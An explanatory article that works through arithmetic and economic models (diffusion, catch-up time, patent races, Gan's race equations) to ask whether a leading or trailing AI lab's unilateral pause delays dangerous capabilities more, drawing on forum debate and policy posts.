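# Whether restraint by the leading AI lab matters more than restraint by a trailing lab

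## The claim, and the arithmetic behind it

An AI lab is a company or research group that trains large artificial intelligence models. A few labs compete to build the most capable ones, and in late 2026 the biggest are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI company. Meta, Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and many smaller firms trail them. Some people who build these systems, and many outside observers, think that AI could soon become capable enough to cause a catastrophe, perhaps even human extinction, and that current safety methods could not prevent it. For them, a delay is worth having because it gives time for safety research, laws and agreements between countries.

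The labs' leaders say they would like more time too. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a Saturday in September. But endorsing a slower pace for everyone is very different from slowing down while rivals carry on. If one lab does hold back alone, does anything dangerous arrive later, and does it matter whether that lab was leading or trailing?

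One view is that restraint by the leading lab matters much more, because the leader shows the other labs what is possible. If it stops, the whole field slows, while a trailing lab can stop with little effect on the others. The opposing view is that the second lab takes over if the leader stops, and that trailing labs matter more than they seem to because the leader hurries for fear of being overtaken.

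The frontier is the most capable AI anywhere at a given date, released or not. For any particular capability, the leader is the lab that would reach it first if nobody held back. The runner-up is the lab that would reach it second, or first if the leader stopped. Every lab behind the leader, including the runner-up, is a trailing lab. The lab with the best public chatbot need not be the leader, because a rival may have a better system that it has not released, or may be about to build one.

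### What a lab can hold back

Restraint means choosing to go slower than one could. A lab can halt its research, withhold a finished model, or keep a result secret, and rivals learn different things in each case.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes two versions of a halt. In the first, a lab stops its frontier training runs, the very large computations that produce a new top model. In the stricter version, it also stops small experiments aimed at making models more capable, which keeps more from other labs because such experiments can turn up ideas that later reach them. Irving would also have the lab move its researchers to safety and product work instead of dismissing them. This matters for delay because researchers who leave for a rival take their know-how with them.

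When a lab finishes a model but withholds it, customers cannot use it, and rivals cannot distill it by training their own weaker models on its outputs. But if the lab publishes the model's test scores, or just explains why it is not releasing the model, every rival learns that such a model can be built, even without learning how. This knowledge is proof of feasibility.

Knowing that a rival has succeeded helps a lab choose what to work on. A research team has more ideas than it has people and computers to try them, and it can't easily tell an approach that will fail from one that will just take a long time. Once a rival has made an approach work, that doubt goes away, and managers who would have funded a small experiment will fund a large one.

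A lab that keeps a result secret can use the capability internally while its rivals still don't know whether the approach works. As long as the secret holds, it denies them proof of feasibility, just as a halt would. Withholding a model that everyone has heard about doesn't hide that proof, although it may still deny rivals the outputs and the method.

### Three labs and a finish line

A capability arrives when the first lab reaches it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of AI development in two competing countries, applies the same rule to countries in its baseline, so the period of danger ends when either one reaches the final milestone.

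If three labs all work at full speed, lab A might reach some capability in month 12, lab B in month 16 and lab C in month 24. If either B or C stops, A still reaches it in month 12. If A stops, B gets there first, in month 16 at the earliest.

If A halts, B reaches the capability in month 16 only if it would have gained nothing from A. Suppose instead that A's success in month 12 would have saved B six months. At month 12, B would then need ten more months on its own, but only four after seeing A succeed. If A halts, B needs all ten and arrives in month 22. A's halt therefore delays the capability by ten months, of which four are A's lead over B and six are the help B didn't get.

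| What happens | First arrival anywhere | B arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody holds back | Month 12 (A) | Month 16 |
| C halts | Month 12 (A) | Month 16 |
| A halts, and B never needed A's example | Month 16 (B) | Month 16 |
| A halts, and B loses six months of help | Month 22 (B) | Month 22 |
| A finishes, announces the model and withholds it | Month 12 (A) | About month 16 |
| A finishes and keeps the result quiet | Month 12 (A) | Month 22 |
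| A and B both halt | Month 24 or later (C) | Never |

If A finishes the work and then withholds or hides the model, neither choice delays anything by the rule of first arrival, because the capability exists inside A from month 12. Secrecy does delay a second lab from getting it. That delay can matter a lot if the worry is about many labs having the capability or what B would go on to build with it, but it matters less if the worry is about what A's model might do inside A.

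Other labs can also limit the delay to less than the sum of lead and lost help. If B had depended on A for ten months instead of six, it would have arrived in month 26 without A. C, if it needed no help from anyone, would have arrived in month 24, so A's halt would have caused a delay of only 12 months. The new date depends on which follower finishes first without the leader, and that may be a lab that is far behind but does its own research.

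By the same arithmetic, A can pause briefly and keep its lead. Irving favours limited or conditional pauses, in which a lab resumes training if the others do not join it. If A pauses for three months and then resumes, it finishes in month 15, still ahead of B, and the world gains three months. A may be able to pause for longer than its four-month lead suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses the term catch-up time for the number of months a leader could halt and still be ahead. If A stopped just short of the finish in month 12 and B learned nothing from A, B would need until month 22 to get there, which gives A about ten months.

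In practice, though, some of what a leading lab knows leaks to its followers. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower makes progress through its own research and also closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month by picking up what the leader already knows, until it catches up. A leader that halts late has therefore already passed on much of what would help the follower. The six months in the example would shrink if A had spent its first eleven months publishing papers and selling access to half-finished versions.

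C's restraint gains no time unless A responds to it. Suppose A would take 14 months at a comfortable pace but finishes in 12 because it feels pursued. If C's departure persuades A to relax, it gains up to two months, even though C was never going to arrive before month 24. Race pressure, the extra speed a lab chooses because of a close rival, can also change what A's halt achieves. B might slow down once it has nobody to chase, or it might speed up because it could now finish first.

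C's restraint can also matter in a way that the rule of first arrival leaves out. *Agreements Have a Clock* includes a variant in which each country's AI programme carries its own risk of catastrophe until that programme is finished, regardless of who finishes first. In that variant, C's halt removes a source of danger even if the arrival date stays the same. Delay is only one measure of what restraint is worth, but the two views disagree most directly about delay.

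### The claim and the reply

The argument that leaders matter appears in a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, an internet forum. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin had urged Anthropic's employees to stop deferring to their chief executive, Dario Amodei, on politics. One participant doubted that Anthropic stopping on its own would lead to meaningfully better outcomes. Another answered that a halt by Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind together plausibly would, because there was "no strong evidence that anyone outside these labs is actually pursuing AGI" as effectively as they were. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) This commenter thought everyone else was play-acting, following the three leaders or stuck on a dead end.

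The commenter's evidence was o1, an OpenAI model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The commenter said many people had already been experimenting with the idea, but other labs committed substantial resources to it only after OpenAI demonstrated a working version. From this, the commenter guessed that a halt by the three labs would delay AGI by 5 to 10 years.

That guess depends much more on how much the followers rely on the leaders than on how far behind they are. If A and B in the example are the leading group and C is everybody else, C trails A by 12 months. The group's halt would then produce a delay of 5 to 10 years only if C also lost 48 to 108 months of help. That lost help would make up most of the delay, and one suggestive example from 2024 is weak evidence for it. The list of leaders has also grown since. Berkowitz counted four big labs in September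 2026, so a halt by the commenter's three would leave one of them running.

The comment is also about a group of labs. Its author claimed less for a single lab, saying that getting any one of the three to stop would be significant mainly as a step towards stopping all three. In the example, if B halts after A has already halted, the date moves from month 22 to month 24 or later, and much later if C had been relying on them both. B's restraint causes no delay while A keeps running, but may add years once A has stopped. A person can accept the figure of 5 to 10 years and still think that a halt by the leader alone would add only months.

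Another participant in the thread thought the dependence extended to individual people. Breakthroughs at the labs often came from a handful of researchers whose direction was unpopular until it worked. The participant wondered what would have happened if Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model, had not pursued it. Someone else might have had the idea a month later, but the participant doubted it. If the participant is right, the delay from a halt depends heavily on where those few researchers go next.

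The reply is that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish little else, as Anthropic put it in a June 2026 statement quoted in Channel Insider's *Anthropic Calls for AI Pause as Industry Races Ahead*. A participant in Samin's thread had made the same point about Anthropic itself, saying that the other labs would carry on with their work.

This reply does not fully answer the claim about delay. When A halts in the example, the front-runner changes, but the capability still arrives ten months later. The reply refutes the claim only if the lead and the lost help are both close to zero, which the statement does not establish.

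It is stronger as a point about who builds AGI first. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Decker (2026) argues that labs need a lead, and some market power, to afford costly precautions such as extra monitoring during training. On Decker's account, if the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would then take more risks. Another participant in Samin's thread imagined an Anthropic employee who puts the chance of doom at 15% if Anthropic builds AGI and 30% if some other company does. For that employee, a ten-month delay might not justify a more dangerous winner. Somebody objected that the 15% applies only if Anthropic gets there first and nobody else builds AGI afterwards.

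One of Anthropic's critics in the thread argued that if the company shut down a business worth billions because it feared causing extinction, the shock would spread through society and reach employees at the other labs. The three-lab example doesn't include this effect, which could slow B and C without changing what they know. The effect depends more on a lab's fame than on its rank, though a leader that stops is probably harder to ignore than a company few people have heard of.

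People were still debating these arguments in November 2026. The blogger Scott Alexander had given the name SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", to a position he opposed, and Irving and Mowshowitz (2026) answered him in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under the definition Mowshowitz quotes, companies that take the danger seriously are morally obliged to stop, even if they expect the race to continue without them. That obligation applies equally to leading and trailing labs. Someone can hold this position on moral grounds without the arithmetic, but would need it to work out what a particular halt would achieve.

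### What has to be measured

Whether the leader's restraint matters more depends on how far ahead it is, how much its work helps the followers, and how much a halt reduces the pressure on the labs still running. Suppose the leader is four months ahead, its work saves the followers six months, and competition from them speeds it up by only two. Its restraint would then cause far more delay than theirs. But if the leader is one month ahead, its work saves the followers one month, and fear of them speeds it up by four, then a trailing lab that could remove that fear by stopping would cause twice as much delay as the leader could. That lab would have to be the one the leader was worried about, however, and when several rivals are close together, stopping any one of them may not relieve much of the pressure.

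Outsiders can roughly estimate the lead by comparing what different labs' models can do and when. Eased pressure is harder to observe because it depends on what a leading lab's managers would have done with less competition. Lost help is even harder to observe. One participant in Samin's thread, a machine-learning expert, had decided about ten years earlier not to advance AI capabilities and could not say how much difference that had made. The expert had come up with several good ideas years early, but might have executed them poorly. Then again, just sitting at OpenAI's lunch table and asking good questions might have sped the company up by 2%.

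## Models of how much a follower depends on the leader

A model can at least show what would follow if the follower lost different amounts of the leader's help. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, bases the numbers for its two countries on judgments about the United States and China. The same equations can describe two labs, although the numbers may not apply to them.

Gan's model covers the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability runs from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. A leader at full speed takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1, and the follower starts six months behind.

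### How help from the leader fades

Gan's name for what the follower picks up from the leader is diffusion. With *a* for a month of the follower's own research, *G* for the gap and δ (delta) for the fixed share of it that diffusion closes each month:

follower's speed = *a* + δ*G*

Suppose the leader is 12 steps ahead and both sides move two steps a month, so the lead is six months. One of the follower's two monthly steps comes from its own research and the other from diffusion, which makes δ one-twelfth. If the leader then halts, the follower at first still moves almost two steps a month. After about three and a half months it has halved the gap, and diffusion adds only half a step a month. The last six steps take nearly five months, so the follower needs 8.3 months in total to close a six-month lead.

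Diffusion slows as a follower catches up, because the follower has fewer of the leader's methods and model outputs left to learn from, and a halted leader produces no new ones. Once the follower draws level, it can advance only through its own research.

The general formula takes a few lines. After a halt, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed, *a* + δ*G*. As the gap shrinks, that speed falls too, at a rate equal to δ times the speed itself, which is exponential decay. The speed starts at *a* + δ*G* and is down to *a* when the gap closes. If *u* = δ*G*/*a* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt, the speed has to fall by a factor of 1 + *u*. Exponential decay at rate δ takes this long to do it:

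catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) / δ

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The lead before the halt was the gap divided by the follower's speed, or *G*/(*a* + δ*G*). Dividing the catch-up time by the lead leaves an expression that contains only *u*:

catch-up time / lead = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

This is Gan's Proposition 1. For a lead of six months, it gives:

| *u* | Share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion | Catch-up time |
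|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | almost none | 6 months |
| 0.25 | 20% | 6.7 months |
| 1 | 50% | 8.3 months |
| 3.9 | 80% | 12 months |

Moderate dependence on the leader adds little to a follower's catch-up time. A follower that gets a fifth of its progress from the leader needs only three weeks longer to catch up than one that gets none. Catch-up time doubles only when the follower gets about four-fifths of its progress from the leader.

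When people say that one lab is some number of months behind another, they often mix up two quantities. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, separates a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the frontier was at the laggard's current level, from a forward-looking gap, which is how long the laggard will take to reach today's frontier. The backward-looking gap can be estimated from past results, but the forward-looking gap is a forecast that depends on assumptions about chips, talent and how much AI itself speeds up the work.

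### Where the 81% comes from

Gan's values for the lead and the catch-up time in the equation come from *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), a set of tentative proposals for American regulation by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group judged that the US was about four to eight months ahead of China, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because much of China's progress came from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in America.

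Gan started from a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time and calculated how much diffusion would produce both. The result is 80% with steady speeds, as shown in the table, and 81% in the full model, which also lets computing power grow and AI speed up AI research. The follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month. If the two countries had the same capability on the same date, the follower's own research would move at about 13% of the leader's full-speed pace.

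In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of the computing power a country puts into research. A follower at 13% of the leader's pace therefore matches what the leader could do with 1.7% of its research computing power. That makes the follower very weak, and most of the model's implications about a halt follow from this weakness.

### If the leader stops for good

Catch-up time is how long the frontier does not advance after the leader halts. More advanced systems are delayed by longer than that, because once the follower catches up, it has to make further advances without a leader to follow, and it makes them more slowly than the leader would have.

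If speeds are steady, a capability that the leader would have reached *M* months after the halt arrives late by the catch-up time plus *M* × *u*. The follower first catches up to where the leader stopped, and then needs *M* × (1 + *u*) months for progress that would have taken the leader *M* months. When *M* is 12, the delay is under ten months if *u* is 0.25, about 20 months if *u* is 1, and nearly five years if *u* is 3.9. If the follower never needed the leader, the delay equals the lead, whatever *M* is.

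In Gan's full model, research capacity at a fixed share of computing power doubles every year instead of staying constant, which shortens the delay. The research a leader accumulates by month *T* is therefore proportional to 2^(*T*/12) − 1, and the model's 18-month path requires 1.83 units on that scale. If the leader halts at the start, the follower draws level in month 12 and then has to accumulate the same 1.83 units at 13% of the leader's rate. That takes until month 48, so the takeoff period ends 30 months later than it would have with the leader at full speed.

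Gan also modeled followers that start equally far behind but depend less on the leader. The catch-up times below are Gan's, and the arrival dates follow from the same equations.

| Follower's initial progress from diffusion | Its own research compared with the leader's | Catch-up time | End of takeoff if the leader stops for good | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 months | month 48 | 30 months |
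| 61% | 27% | 9.1 months | month 37 | 19 months |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 months | month 31 | 13 months |
| None | 71% (half the leader's computing power) | 6.0 months | month 24 | 6 months |
| None | 100% (equal computing power) | 4.4 months | month 19.7 | 1.7 months |

Every follower in this table starts six months behind, but the delay ranges from less than two months to two and a half years. The size of the lead alone is therefore a poor guide to what the leader's restraint would achieve. When the follower has equal computing power, the delay is shorter than the lead, because the follower would have closed most of the gap before the end even without the leader's restraint.

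The AI Futures Project thinks that the US can gain at most about a year by slowing down alone, but its estimate covers only how long the US could hold back without China passing it. A leader willing to be passed can delay later capabilities by much more, which explains the apparent conflict with the delay in the top row.

If the follower stops instead, the leader still finishes in month 18. This follows from an assumption in Gan's equations that the leader neither learns from the follower nor speeds up because of it. The model can estimate how much the leader's restraint is worth, but it cannot support the claim that a trailing lab's restraint is worth nothing.

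### A leader that slows down without halting

Gan's Proposition 2 covers a leader that keeps moving at a reduced pace. In the 12-step example, suppose the leader drops from two steps a month to one and a half. The follower gains on it, receives less diffusion as the gap narrows, and slows down too. The gap settles at six steps, where both move at the same speed. The leader stays ahead, but if it later had to halt, the follower would catch it in 4.9 months instead of the 8.3 it would need from 12 steps behind.

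If the leader slows to half a step a month, the follower overtakes it after about 13 months, because the follower's own research moves it one step a month. In general, the follower overtakes the leader if and only if the leader moves more slowly than the follower's own research would carry it and doesn't reach the end first.

Because the calibrated follower is so weak, the leader could slow down a great deal without being overtaken. It normally puts half of its computing power into making its models more capable. It could cut that share to 0.86% and never fall behind, but if it cut the share to 0.5%, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. A leader that kept to the 0.86% minimum would still finish first, in about month 47. That is 29 months late, almost the same delay as a permanent halt would cause.

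The cut has to be this deep because modest ones achieve little. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) calculates that, in the same takeoff model, cutting the research share from 50% to 25% moves the finish only from month 18 to month 22.1. The delay is short because research speed falls by less than half and the slower lab does more of its work later, when it has more chips.

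In Gan's scenario, a shorter delay is safer than the longest one. If the leader uses only the minimum share of its computing power for research, the follower, which has a weaker safety programme, is close behind it through the most dangerous part of the takeoff period. Gan puts the chance of a catastrophe in either country at 72% in that case. If the leader uses 2.5% instead, it finishes about nine months earlier and the chance falls to 57%, compared with 80% if both race. These probabilities rest on an illustrative assumption, again from the AI Futures Project, that a single full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of ending in disaster. The ranking is more interesting than the exact probabilities, because it means that a supporter of restraint could reasonably prefer a shorter delay.

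A leader could also make its restraint more effective by leaking less. In the calibrated model, halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months. Anthropic describes a 2028 scenario in which American policymakers take both approaches, by disrupting distillation and tightening chip export controls. A single lab can do little about a rival's chips, but it has some control over who can copy its models.

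### How much weight the result can bear

The 81% figure is not evidence that a halted leader would stay ahead for a year, because Gan calculated that level of dependence by assuming a catch-up time of a year. The AI Futures Project had reasoned in the other direction, from heavy Chinese dependence to a catch-up time of about a year, so citing Gan's calculation in support of the Project's estimate is circular. Gan does call the 81% an implication of the model and not a measurement. The judgment behind it takes up one sentence in a post that the Project's team put together in about a week.

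The inference is also sensitive to the length of the lead. If catch-up takes 12 months, diffusion supplies 58% of the follower's progress when the lead is eight months and 94% when it is four. Both leads are within the Project's range.

Computing power offers a rough independent check. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China at about nine to one. By Gan's square-root rule, a country with a ninth of the leader's computing power would do research at a third of the leader's pace, not 13%. An earlier post by the AI Futures Project compared individual companies, because AI progress depends on how many chips one project can use. It estimated that OpenAI had 5 to 10% of the world's advanced computing power and DeepSeek barely 1%. By the same rule, DeepSeek would do research at between a third and slightly under half of OpenAI's pace.

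Followers of that strength fall in or near the second and third rows of the table. They would catch a halted leader in roughly eight or nine months, and a permanent halt would delay the end of takeoff by about 12 to 19 months. The one-year judgment is right only if Chinese labs get considerably less out of each chip than American labs do, which they might if they lack the ideas or the experienced staff. But the square-root rule is an assumption, so this check only suggests that 30 months is somewhat high.

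The results also depend on the form of the diffusion term. Gan assumes that the follower picks up a constant fraction of the gap each month. If instead everything the leader learned reached the follower exactly six months later, through papers, public models and people changing jobs, the leader's earlier discoveries would keep arriving at the full rate for six months after it halted. Even a follower that could do little research itself would draw level in those six months, and only then would its progress become very slow. Someone who saw it catch up that quickly might wrongly conclude that it had never needed the leader.

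Proof of feasibility fits the equation even less well. A lab can learn in an afternoon that a rival's method works, not at a rate of 10.6% of the gap each month, and may then spend a year reproducing it. That knowledge can also be most useful to a lab that is nearly level and has to choose between several expensive projects, but Gan's diffusion term goes to zero as the gap closes.

Even a correct estimate of China's dependence on the US would overstate its dependence on any one American lab's continued progress. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that what matters is how large the gap would be if the US slowed down. They separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the US through distillation, espionage, returning researchers, smuggled chips and the use of American models as tools. A halt at one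 American lab would not stop chip smuggling, and if the lab kept selling its existing models, rivals could still use them in their research.

Two labs in the same country can also buy the same chips and hire from the same pool of people, so the bottom row of the table, with equal computing power and a catch-up time of 4.4 months, may describe a close runner-up better than the top row does. The bottom row leaves out diffusion, so a runner-up that also learned from the leader would catch up even sooner. But the row also assumes that the runner-up turns chips into progress as well as the leader does. People who argue for the leader's importance reject this assumption, because they think followers lack direction more than equipment. If they are right, a runner-up could have all the chips it wanted and still belong near the top of the table.

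Gan also fixes the follower's research programme in advance, so a follower that ends up in the lead cannot change its pace or attract new investors.

### What happens when a paused lab resumes

If the leading lab pauses for a year, the resulting delay may be shorter than a year. In *Cruxes for overhang*, the research group AI Impacts describes two simple possibilities. The lab might continue from where it stopped at its old rate and end up a full year late, or it might jump to where it would have been without the pause, because chips and ideas kept improving in the meantime. AI Impacts thinks the truth lies somewhere in between but doesn't claim to know where.

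The same unknown determines how much of its lead the leader loses by pausing and how much time everyone else gains. If the lab returns immediately to its old path, it loses none of its lead, but capabilities due after the restart arrive no later than they would have without the pause. If it continues from where it stopped, the world gains the full year and the leader loses a year of its lead. The earlier example, in which a three-month pause moved lab A's finish from month 12 to month 15, relies on the second possibility.

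Gan's model falls in between. The leader resumes at the capability where it stopped, but its stock of chips doubles every six months during the pause, so it then progresses faster than before. If it pauses for 12 months at the start of takeoff, it finishes in month 23, about five months later than it would have without the pause. If it pauses for 36 months, it finishes in month 39.6, less than four months after restarting. The follower passes the leader's paused capability level in month 12, but working alone it would need until month 48 to finish, so the leader still finishes first.

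A leader that resumes work after a pause doesn't have to use all its extra chips for capability research. The companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), shows that a lab starting a year late could repeat its original schedule, exactly 12 months behind, using one-eighth of its computing power for capability research instead of one-half. It could use the rest for safety research. On that schedule, the pause gains the whole year. The time gained therefore depends partly on what the lab does afterwards, so a promise to pause commits the lab to much less delay than it seems to unless the lab also promises to restart slowly.

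AI Impacts gives several reasons why a paused lab might return weaker than Gan assumes. Labs learn by doing, so a very large training run goes better if the lab has recently completed one a tenth of the size. A lab that stops releasing better models also loses some of the revenue, investment, talent, useful data and research help that new models bring. In Gan's model, the leader keeps doubling its computing power throughout the pause, which would require continued funding. If that funding ran out, the pause would delay later capabilities by more, and the leader would be less likely to regain its lead.

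The timing of a pause also matters. In Gan's equations, a nine-month pause at the start of takeoff delays the end of takeoff by less than four months, because the leader does nearly all of its research afterwards with a much larger stock of chips. The same pause beginning in month 15 delays the end by almost eight months, because by then the leader has done three-quarters of the research, leaving little for the extra chips to speed up. AI Impacts also favours gaining time late, but because safety researchers can learn more when they have powerful models to study.

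## Models of how a trailing lab changes the leader's pace

Gan's two-country model leaves out race pressure, but the strongest case for caring about trailing labs is that they may set the leader's speed.

### Close rivals and distant ones

Economists have studied this kind of pressure since the 1980s in models of patent races, in which firms spend money on research and the first to finish gets the patent. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it were the only player, and that the rival affects the winner only in the first stage, if at all. In a race like that, the follower's withdrawal would change very little, because the leader mostly ignores it.

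That race involves no luck, but the same two economists added some in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). Their main model is a tug-of-war. *On the Trail of Lost Pennies* (2022), a mathematical study of such games, describes it as a contest along a line of positions, where each firm wins by reaching its own end. The leader makes more effort than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows. When the firms are level, one lucky step can decide who wins. A firm far behind needs several lucky steps in a row just to draw level, so it has less reason to try, and the leader can ease off too.

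Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same pattern in a two-stage race, where both firms work harder if the follower catches up. In 2001, Philippe Aghion and three co-authors, including Harris and Vickers, built step-by-step innovation into a model of economic growth. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found some experimental support. They paired people in laboratory patent races, and average effort was highest when the two players were tied.

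However, being close behind may not be enough to make the leader go faster. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a 1983 paper by Drew Fudenberg and three co-authors, models a race in which a follower with almost as good a chance as the leader still gives up unless it can jump ahead. An AI lab that can only repeat what the leader has done may therefore put little pressure on it, even from a few months behind. A lab that might find a better method first is a more serious threat. If so, the followers that depend most on the leader are the least likely to speed it up.

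Patent races are an imperfect guide to AI because a firm that loses one gets nothing, whereas an AI lab that is a year behind can still sell its models. The trailing lab therefore has less reason to give up than a firm losing a patent race, and it may take more risks instead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose in each round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. Fear of falling behind, early habits and the opponent's behaviour influenced the unsafe choices, as well as appetite for risk. A follower that chose safe moves might therefore have made the leader less likely to choose unsafe ones, although a game played for small stakes is weak evidence about how a lab's managers would react.

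### Why the runner-up may matter most

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that trade safety for speed. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds AI first, and its project ends in disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity between the teams.

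Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ (delta). The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level at least Δ below the leader's, which would give it an expected value of *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). Undercutting the leader is therefore worthwhile only if *es* is greater than Δ. The leader can be as safe as it likes up to that point, so it chooses:

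leader's safety = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

For example, suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and enmity is 0.5. The leader is 0.2 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60% risk of disaster. Only the runner-up's restraint lowers that risk. If the runner-up leaves the race, the leader's lead doubles, its safety level rises to 0.8 and the risk falls to 20%. If the last-place team leaves, nothing changes. If the top team leaves, the runner-up takes over with the same 0.2 lead, so the risk is still 60%.

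Extra teams usually add danger because they tend to narrow the gap between the top two teams. When capabilities are random and the range of possible capabilities equals *e*, the average risk is 67% with two teams, 75% with three and 83% with five. However, Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams can reduce the danger if teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters enough compared with risk-taking, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that cut corners.

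The model does not include dates, so we cannot use it to estimate a delay in months. But if precautions take time, a leader that has room to take more of them will also finish later.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two unequal countries that each choose to race or pause. When they are nearly level, both race unless they think a catastrophe would be very severe. When the gap is wide, at some levels of severity the leader pauses while the follower keeps racing, because the leader is likely to win even at a slower pace. So if the follower fell further back, the leader could switch from racing to pausing. Because the countries can only race or pause, the model doesn't show how much a leader would slow down if its lead grew by a few months.

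### What makes three identical labs hurry

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* expresses the effect of race pressure in months. Three identical labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Each wants to finish soon, survive and win a commercial prize. If each lab chooses for itself, all three spend half their computing power on this research and the takeoff period lasts 18 months. A common rule that maximized their joint value would cut the share to 0.06% and lengthen the period to 69 months.

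Part of the difference comes from the contest for the prize. If lab *n* finishes in month *T*ₙ, its chance of winning is:

e^(−κ*T*ₙ) divided by the sum of the same term for every lab

Gan's model uses κ (kappa) to measure how much a head start matters. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. A lab that finishes a year before two tied rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are tied. A lab that slows down alone reduces its odds, but if every lab finishes a month later, nobody's odds change.

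The rest comes from what Gan calls the hazard externality. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three labs' stakes, but each lab cares only about its own, so it counts only a third of the harm its speed may cause.

To combine the two, Gan defines the value of a month, *V*, as the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, a running total of the monthly risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule, the labs accept another month if *V* is at least *r*, the rate at which they discount future gains. A racing lab accepts it only if:

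*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

*N* is the number of labs, and π is the prize's share of the labs' combined potential gain. The hazard externality multiplies *r* by *N*, and the contest adds the other term. With three labs, *r* at 0.25% a month and π at one half, a racing lab requires about 8.3% a month before it will wait, which is 33 times the level under the common rule.

| What drives the labs | Share of computing power for research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
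|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 37-month figure is not in Gan's paper but follows from its equations. The two forces strengthen each other, because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger will take more risks to win the same prize.

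The 18 months are an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project's scenario. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and chose κ to produce that share. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but it doesn't measure how strong the contest is. The 69 months also depend on a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. With a 25% chance, the common rule would set the research share at 0.72%, and the same equations would give about 48 months.

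### If one of the three stops

Gan's Proposition 2 is that adding a lab makes every lab less willing to wait. The takeoff period lasts 27.7 months with two labs, 18 with three and 14.6 with four. If one of three labs left, the other two would slow down and take almost ten months longer, even though both could still finish in 18 months.

This result depends on Gan's assumption that the industry's total hazard at any given research share is the same however many labs there are. When one of three labs leaves, each remaining lab's contribution to the total therefore rises from a third to a half, and the labs slow down partly because their own research has become more dangerous. Gan makes this assumption to isolate the effect of competition, not to estimate how the hazard would change if a real lab left.

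If each lab's hazard stays the same instead, the departure has much less effect. The minimum value a month must have for the remaining two labs to wait falls from 8.3% to 7.5%, rather than to 5.0%. If there were four labs at the start, one lab's departure would raise this minimum slightly, from 8.0% to 8.3%, so the other three would race a little harder.

Gan holds each lab's hazard fixed in this way when calculating the effects of one lab's restraint. One lab commits to a lower research share, and its two rivals choose their best responses. The finishing dates below follow from Gan's equations.

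| Restrained lab's research share | Each rival's research share | Rivals finish | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three labs adopted the restrained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | month 18 | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | month 18.5 | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | month 18.7 | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | month 20 | 57% | 6% |

Cutting a lab's share to 0.06% nearly removes it from the race but delays the first arrival by only two months. The cut lowers the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, but about 14 of those points come from the lab's own research becoming safer and would remain even if its rivals didn't slow down.

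A smaller step back may achieve even less. When one lab slows slightly, its rivals' chances of winning improve. That gives them more to lose in a catastrophe, but it can also make each month of head start worth more to them. Gan shows that with *N* labs, rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab keeps without it, and speed up if it is worth less. This threshold is three times for three labs and eight times for four. Gan's main scenario has three labs and a prize exactly at the threshold, so a very small step back has no effect on the rivals.

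Proposition 2 also holds every lab's resources fixed. If a departing lab's chips and researchers went to its rivals, those rivals could speed up even though they faced less competition.

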